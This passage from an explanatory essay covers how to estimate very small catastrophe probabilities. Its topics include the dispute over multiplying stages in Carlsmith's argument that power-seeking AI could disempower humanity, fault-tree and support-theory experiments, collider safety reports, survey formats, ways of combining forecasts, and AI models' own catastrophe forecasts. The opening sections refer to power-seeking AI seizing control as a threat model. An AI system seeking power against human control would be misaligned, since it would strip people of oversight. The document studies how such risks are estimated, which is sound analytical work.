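| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.21% |

Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' final products differ by a factor of about 25, but the two sides nearly agree on the first four premises taken together. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, and the superforecasters' imply 10.4%. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of the chance that this damage would grow into a complete loss of human control, which differ eightfold. The last premise adds another factor of 2.4, and Carlsmith regards it as largely a question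 of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Comparing only the overall estimates would not have shown where the two sides disagree. Forecasters also use trees of conditional questions to choose near-term questions worth testing.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the premises. Multiplication may have pushed their answers down, but the gap could also arise without any mistake by the forecasters, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, which gives a product of 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%.

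Carlsmith said that the written reviews had changed his view little, although the results made him somewhat more sceptical of it. He also noticed a tension in the superforecasters' answers. The forecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in his first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. He doubted that the difference between the two definitions was large enough to explain the gap.

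### The dispute over multiplication

Nobody disputes the rule itself. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The argument is about whether people can supply the right numbers for it, and whether the catastrophe really requires every step.

People who favour long chains think that a plausible story makes it easy to overlook how much has to go right, or wrong. Suppose a plan to deflect an asteroid needs early detection, international agreement, a working spacecraft, a successful launch, an accurate interception and a strong enough push. If each step has an 85% chance of success given the ones before it, the plan has a 0.85⁶, or 38%, chance of working, so it will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. Psychologists have found a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than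 one of its parts.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He also thinks working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. But businesses can measure their rates, which nobody can do for the rate at which trillion-dollar AI accidents lead to human disempowerment.

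A short argument can also contain more conditions than it appears to. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the case for AI risk in three steps: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for humans, and such systems would then take control of the future. She finds gaps in each. In the first step, for example, companies may want systems that reliably do a job rather than ones that seize every opportunity to advance a goal. In the second, an AI's values might differ from a person's no more than another person's do. Grace puts no probabilities on the gaps and thinks some of them can probably be filled. But anyone who gives each step a single probability is also judging, perhaps without noticing, how likely these further conditions are to hold.

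In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the opposing view its name, the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". Someone commits it by listing many stages on the way to an event, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, which he reported as 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

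A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose Trump is equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 90%, or a weak one, who passes each with probability 10%. Before the race, his chance at every individual stage is 50%, just as in Silver's list. But his chance of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.266,

or about 27%, which is 17 times Silver's product. Each success is evidence that Trump is strong, so the chance of passing the next stage rises from 50% to 82%, then 89%, then about 90%. Multiplying those conditional probabilities gives the right answer. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 81%, close to the market's figure.

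Silver may still have been right to start with a low number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that his clearer mistake was to imply that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only even odds at each remaining one. Yudkowsky thinks that people who know they should condition on earlier stages still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. He adds that people forget other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding stages can drive almost any estimate towards zero.

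In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), van Gelder suggests that this analysis may help explain the opposite error, in which people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. Steps in everyday life often depend on each other, so a habit of not multiplying could serve people well until they meet a chain whose steps are independent.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. For the six-premise version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%,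 or 69% overall. He took the drop as a sign that the format had affected even him.

That drop is much smaller than the gap between 69% and 5%. People who believe the risk is high need not get a low estimate from a long chain. Drift towards 50% cannot explain the superforecasters' low figure either, since they gave the fifth premise a probability of only 5%. They could still have failed to imagine a world in which the first four premises had come true.

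Soares also objected that Carlsmith's list treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every condition to hold, when survival could equally be that outcome. Someone might think that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Accepting both this chain and Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe leaves 72.5% unassigned, so at least one of the chains must be wrong. Comparing the two is a better test than Carlsmith's own restatement of his premises in optimistic terms, which kept the same structure and so gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

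Carlsmith replied that the survival chain is too strict, because humanity might survive without all three conditions. If it always survives when all three hold and has an even chance otherwise, the total is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%. More generally, he thinks arguments have a real structure that a good breakdown should reveal. Being hit by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, requires three separate unlikely events, so an estimate has to multiply their probabilities. If one underlying factor drives several steps, it should become a premise itself. He also agreed with part of the criticism, saying he had considered raising the probability of his fifth premise because a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely tied to full disempowerment than he had assumed.

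*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes can cause the opposite mistake. If a disaster has eight independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%, the chance of at least one occurring is 7.7%. If a worried analyst puts each at 5%, which may not seem like much of an exaggeration, the total becomes 34%. Someone who wants a particular answer can keep adding routes to raise the estimate or steps to lower it.

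### How splitting an event changes judgment

Experiments confirm that the layout of a fault tree affects people's estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied judgments about why a car might fail to start. Experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group saw a tree with three of the branches missing. People should have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to the omission.

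Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two made people judge that cause to be more important. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not adjust fully for them.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis and s(A) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of H is

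s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

"Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer description brings more examples to mind. Suppose the short description has a support (perceived strength of evidence) of 2 and all other causes of death have 8, so people judge an accident 20% likely. If the parts of the longer description have a total support of 3, the judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. Tversky and Koehler found that listing the parts of the alternative instead lowers the judged probability of the original event. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies, such as the number of cases in 100, than when they estimated the probability of a single case.

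Support theory describes what happens when someone divides an event into different ways it could occur, such as death by drowning or by electrocution. Carlsmith divided an event into steps that must all occur, and the danger there is that middling probabilities multiply into a small one. So an analyst who writes "an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI takeover" will tend to get a higher total than one who writes "a man-made catastrophe", and an analyst who splits the AI takeover into ten required steps may get a lower figure. It therefore makes sense to estimate the event both whole and in parts, and to recheck both estimates if they differ widely.

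For catastrophes, the missing branches are probably the more serious problem. People cannot add a branch they have not thought of, and the experiments suggest that readers of an incomplete tree will not notice how much is missing.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for a mistake anywhere in a risk assessment, including a missing branch. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster. It can happen in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is unsound, and these possibilities do not overlap, so

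P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and unsound).

Each term on the right is a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition:

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose the argument looks strong and has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the disaster would be unlikely even then, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The total is

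10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million. The corrected risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Rounding errors seldom overturn a conclusion, though, so these rates are at best a rough guide to how often safety arguments fail.

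Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into three kinds: the theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

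The correction matters mainly for extreme estimates. An added risk of one in a million hardly changes an estimate of 10%. Almost any mistake in a very low estimate means that the true risk is higher, and almost any mistake in a very high one means that it is lower. Someone who thinks the risk is Soares's 77% if his argument is sound and 5% if it is not, and who gives the argument a 30% chance of being unsound, should estimate the risk at 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 55%.

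### The collider safety reports

Physicists' assurances about particle colliders are a natural test case because the probabilities are minute and the feared outcome is the destruction of the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, one influential analysis used cosmic-ray collisions in space to set an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the stated limit.

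Ord and colleagues also say that the safety case was flawed because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies without correcting for survivors' biased view of the past. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. But the omission may not have been an error if Thomas is right that survivors can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. Even if it was, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit on the risk was 2,000 times lower than the original, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

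Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the main safety analysis in 2008 and gave no figure for the probability. However, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is unsound makes such a number almost irrelevant. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, and the risk would then be only one in a billion, the total is 10⁻¹³, which is still tiny but 10²⁷ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

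Giddings and Mangano's argument is much stronger than that single number because it has several layers. They argue first that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that the Earth would have trapped. If that is wrong too, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design. Three independent arguments that each had a 1-in-100 chance of failing would all fail only one time in a million. These three are not fully independent because they all rely on current physics, and a shared error would undermine them all, like the power cut that disables both sensors.

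Even so, Ord and colleagues thought that the safety report should not settle the question. They calculated that keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000, with a world population of 6.5 billion, would require a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million (1,000 / 6.5 billion). If the report's argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such a low figure, and counting the loss of future generations would make the requirement even stricter.

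The formula does not supply that figure either. Here is the corrected risk for a report that says one in a billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Corrected risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The missing number is roughly how likely someone would think the disaster was if they had never seen the argument. For a collider, that depends on how seriously to take a disaster that no established theory predicts. Physicists' calculations cannot settle this, because the number applies only if those calculations have failed. Ord and colleagues faced the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil, since no argument for its safety is certain either. They replied that there is no plausible way for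 a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Critics of the collider had at least proposed mechanisms, although a proposed mechanism may still be extremely improbable.

Ord and colleagues also applied the correction to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should be taken at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure. This assumes that the risk is one in a million if they are right, which depends on the same guess about what happens if the safety argument fails. The Large Hadron Collider has since run for years without disaster, but this is almost no evidence about which figure is right, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived under either.

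## Asking people and AI models for very small probabilities

Many of the methods above require someone to estimate a probability by judgment, such as the chance of disaster if a safety argument turns out to be unsound. That probability may be far below 1%, and few people have practice with numbers so small. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

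People usually ignore remote dangers, but give them too much weight once somebody asks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included both reactions in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people make risky choices. Training may not help much. In a 1948 experiment, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overrated low probabilities and underrated high ones, just as students did. One curve that can describe this distortion is

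t(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ),

where p is the true probability, t(p) is how likely the event seems, and researchers choose δ and γ to fit people's answers. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, values picked here for illustration, a risk of 1 in a million seems like 0.1%, 1 in 10,000 seems like 1%, and 1% seems like 9%. Someone with this curve would rank dangers correctly but would shrink a hundredfold difference between two tiny risks to a tenfold one.

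### How the answer format changes the estimate

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1%) and experts (6%). The institute then surveyed the same group again with a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

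| Extinction by 2100 | First survey, as a percentage | Second survey, as "1 in X" with examples | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second form changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment cannot show which caused the drop. People mostly see percentages used for everyday events such as rain and elections, and "1 in X" odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, so the format alone could lower their answers. The examples could also act as anchors, which are numbers that pull later guesses towards them. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group the same rare examples as percentages and another group only common examples as "1 in X" odds.

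When Karger's team removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers express a ranking of dangers, and analysts should not use them as probabilities in a cost-benefit calculation.

The historical record gives some reason to doubt the lower figures, though it cannot show that 5% is right. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years, and a species with that average lifespan has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of dying out in any 78 years, the time from 2022 to 2100. An estimate of 1 in 15 million therefore implies that modern humanity is about 700 times safer, despite having nuclear weapons. That may be true, since people now live on every continent and can prepare for disasters, but it is a strong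 claim to base on a number entered in a blank.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. Their answers would probably change less, because superforecasters use probabilities regularly and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament. But the effect on the public was so large that a factor a thousand times smaller would still divide the experts' estimates by 750.

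### Comparison events and cut-offs

Comparison events can still be useful if they give people a sense of scale. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger acknowledged that one success is weak evidence that the method works.

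The risks given for comparison events need to cover the same length of time. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of death at 1 in 3.5 million from terrorism, 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. If the annual flood figure is set beside a lifetime risk of 1 in 300,000 for lightning, floods look about 27 times less deadly than lightning. Over an 80-year life, though, the flood risk is about 1 in 100,000, three times the risk from lightning.

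The Forecasting Research Institute named better ways of asking for low probabilities as a research priority in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov then led an experiment on them. Researchers can score answers to questions about rare deaths, such as those from lightning or falling fridges, because they know roughly how often these deaths happen. Karger said in 2024 that, with a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking had given more accurate answers than others, but he did not know whether the result would hold up. He hoped to work up to harder questions where a base rate exists but is less relevant, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, though even these are very different from questions about extinction.

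Organisers can also let forecasters choose the numbers. A form about pandemic deaths might have cut-offs at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million, which show forecasters what its designers consider plausible. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, instead ask people for several predictions of a quantity, with payments that depend linearly on the errors. Someone who makes a single prediction under a linear penalty does best to give the median of their beliefs, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Several predictions reveal more of the distribution without anyone having to state a probability. Eyting and Schmidt tested the method in a laboratory experiment. It works for quantities with an observable outcome, such as next year's deaths from floods, but not for extinction, which is a yes-or-no event that would leave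 nobody to make or receive the payments.

### Checks for coherence

Probabilities must be consistent with each other even when nobody can check them against events. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance by 2030, and the chance from all causes combined cannot be lower than the chance from any one of them. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance each to extinction by nuclear war, by pandemic and by AI. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the total must be at least 3%, and an answer of 1% for extinction from any cause would contradict the other three answers.

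Researchers can use such rules to correct answers or to decide whose answers to trust more. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes "coherentization", a statistical adjustment that makes judgments obey the laws of probability and can improve their accuracy. If someone gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, the adjustment might change these to 55% and 45%. Another approach gives more weight to people whose answers are more coherent. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reports that earlier research found this could also improve accuracy. Neither method would have fixed the public survey, because 5% for all causes and 2% for AI are coherent together, and so are 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million.

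Breaking a probability down by cause can also distort people's estimates of it. Earlier experiments found that people judge an outcome to be less likely after they learn the probability of every path to it. If ten mutually exclusive paths each have a 3% chance, the outcome has a 30% chance, but a reader might come away thinking it is 3%. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*. They found that a small group of people with extremely low answers was responsible for much of the effect, and suspected that people were misinterpreting the numbers. The support-theory experiments found the opposite effect, but there the researchers listed causes without probabilities.

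In a survey on 24 AI risks, 272 experts estimated the chances of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. The chance of at least one such outcome depends on how much the risks overlap. If the 18 risks were independent, it would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it could be little more than 10%. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, which is a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. The answer format may also have raised the estimates, since people tend to spread probability across the categories they are shown, and an even spread over five levels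 would put 20% on the worst.

### Combining the answers

Even when everyone answers carefully, the group's estimate depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose three people give 0.01%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.6%. To calculate the last figure, the organisers convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0063, which converts back to a probability of 0.0063/1.0063.

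Changing one answer shows what each method is sensitive to:

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 60% | 20.3% | 1% | 1.1% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer. The geometric mean is sensitive to both very high and very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero. The median does not change across the four rows, which protects it from careless answers but also discards what a well-informed outlier knows.

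The right average depends on why people disagree. If exactly one of the three is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is the mean of their estimates. If they have all seen similar evidence and made errors that multiply the odds up or down, the geometric mean is better because it tends to cancel those errors. For catastrophes, nobody knows whether the person at 20% has understood something the others missed or just picked a number that sounded cautious. The median seems a sensible default, though anyone who reports it should also report the spread.

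Some researchers also adjust the combined forecast. Averages tend to be too close to the middle, and *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* explains how to push them towards 0 or 1 with the same curve as above, but with γ greater than 1. This usually improves accuracy, but it can reduce it when the group starts out biased or most of its members are wrong. With γ = 2 and δ = 1, a 1% forecast of catastrophe would become 0.01%, and researchers would have no outcome to check whether that was an improvement.

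### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff at policy think tanks.

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at the 10% threshold, counting only deaths among people alive when the five-year period began. Panellists were estimating the chance of the event itself, whereas an earlier wave included predictions of other panellists' answers. The institute had to correct a report that presented those predictions as ordinary probabilities.

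Forecasters also answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario given | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
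| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the risk is five times as high by 2050 as with slow progress, and more than 12 times as high by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

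The three columns also allow a rough coherence check. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% is 2%. The other rows should imply the same chance, since all three refer to the same scenarios, but the 2030 figures imply 24% and the 2100 figures imply 38%. The mismatch may arise because progress could also happen at an intermediate speed, or because medians do not add up as neatly as one person's probabilities do.

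The median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With rapid progress, the 2100 figure was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

The experts thought smaller disasters were far more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. They also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, so their medians imply about a 15% chance by then. This is hard to reconcile with the University of Queensland survey, in which experts gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing losses on a similar scale, or worse, over roughly the same period. Experts in one survey had to assume that nobody would act to reduce the risks, while those in the other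 gave estimates for a single event. The results suggest that survey design can affect the answers of AI experts as well as those of the public.

### Forecasts from AI models

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts from AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and includes at most one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

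The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process. Each model works as an agent: it chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The combined forecast is the median of the four, with equal weight for each. Models don't get tired, so the institute can ask about many more outcomes and dates than human forecasters would put up with. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the first forecasts with those of the expert panel, which had answered similar questions a few months earlier:

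| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AI models | Expert panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two forecasts therefore averaged 6%, and neither was below 4.5%. Three of the models roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was the outlier. The mean is about 5.3%, close to the median, so the choice of average matters much less here than in the example with three people.

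Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of how to combine AI forecasts, cites evidence that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. The four models in AIRO also come from just two companies. If the errors of n forecasts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a ρ of 0.8, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts.

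The forecasts also look odd when split by date. For the first 12 months, the models gave a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 0.01% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 0.03% for other causes. For the period to the end of 2030, they gave 1.1% and 0.47%, which leaves 0.63% for other causes. The risk from other causes therefore averages about 0.18% a year after the first year, six times the first year's rate. The risk from nuclear war and natural pandemics is unlikely to rise sixfold in September 2027, when the first year ends. Part of the jump may come from the wording, since a war that begins in the first year might not kill a tenth of humanity until later, and subtracting one median from another gives only an approximate result. But the models may also have trouble with very small probabilities, as people do.

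### How far to trust the models

The main reason to take AI forecasts seriously is that the best systems now do about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated records such as share prices, and its market questions come from prediction platforms. As late as October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found superforecasters modestly ahead in *How well can large language models predict the future?* According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they extended the trend in AI performance and projected parity around late 2026.

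It came a few months sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no detectable difference in accuracy between several systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models that search for current information and break questions into smaller ones. It was the first system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

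Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may copy the market prices they see, and cites a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5. Dominus (2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none reliably beat the market price they had received. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying a good price is a reasonable way to forecast an election, but it will not help much with a catastrophe that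 has no reliable price.

A separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus supports the claim that AI models forecast nearly as well as people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Adding more bots made their combined forecast worse, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

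These contests provide little evidence about how accurate forecasts are below 1%. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, and errors in the probabilities of rare events barely change a forecaster's expected score. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.01% worsens it by about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.5's score was 0.101, about a thousand times as large, so a system could make this hundredfold error on every remote danger and still match superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as an open question whether good calibration on the benchmark would extend to vaguer questions about the distant future.

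AI models also learn from human writing, which includes years of argument about AI risk. AIRO's models can search the web too, so they may read the expert panel's forecasts before giving their own. Their agreement with the experts therefore adds little independent confirmation. When they give higher figures, as they did for 2050, the reason could be better judgment or the greater coverage that alarming predictions get.

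One experiment in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared AI panels with human ones on estimates published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The panels estimated how often an attacker would succeed in developing malicious software with help from AI models of different abilities. Opus 4.1 ranked the cases in the same order as the human experts but gave consistently higher risks, and its estimates differed from one human group's by about 13 percentage points on average. For catastrophes, a correct ranking would help people decide which danger to work on first, but not how much to spend on it.

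Forecasters have been particularly poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One such miss proves little, and a run of them is weaker evidence than it seems, because unexpectedly fast progress would make many forecasts wrong at once. Some experts deny that there is a problem. But if forecasters do underestimate AI progress, and rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe as much as the expert panel thinks, their estimates of that risk are probably also too low.

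### Conditional and causal forecasts

AIRO's models also make conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming that the score reaches the 75th percentile of that forecast, a level the model gives it a one-in-four chance of exceeding. In September 2026, this assumption raised the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

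AI models may be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional forecasts. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and thought that in November 2026 the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

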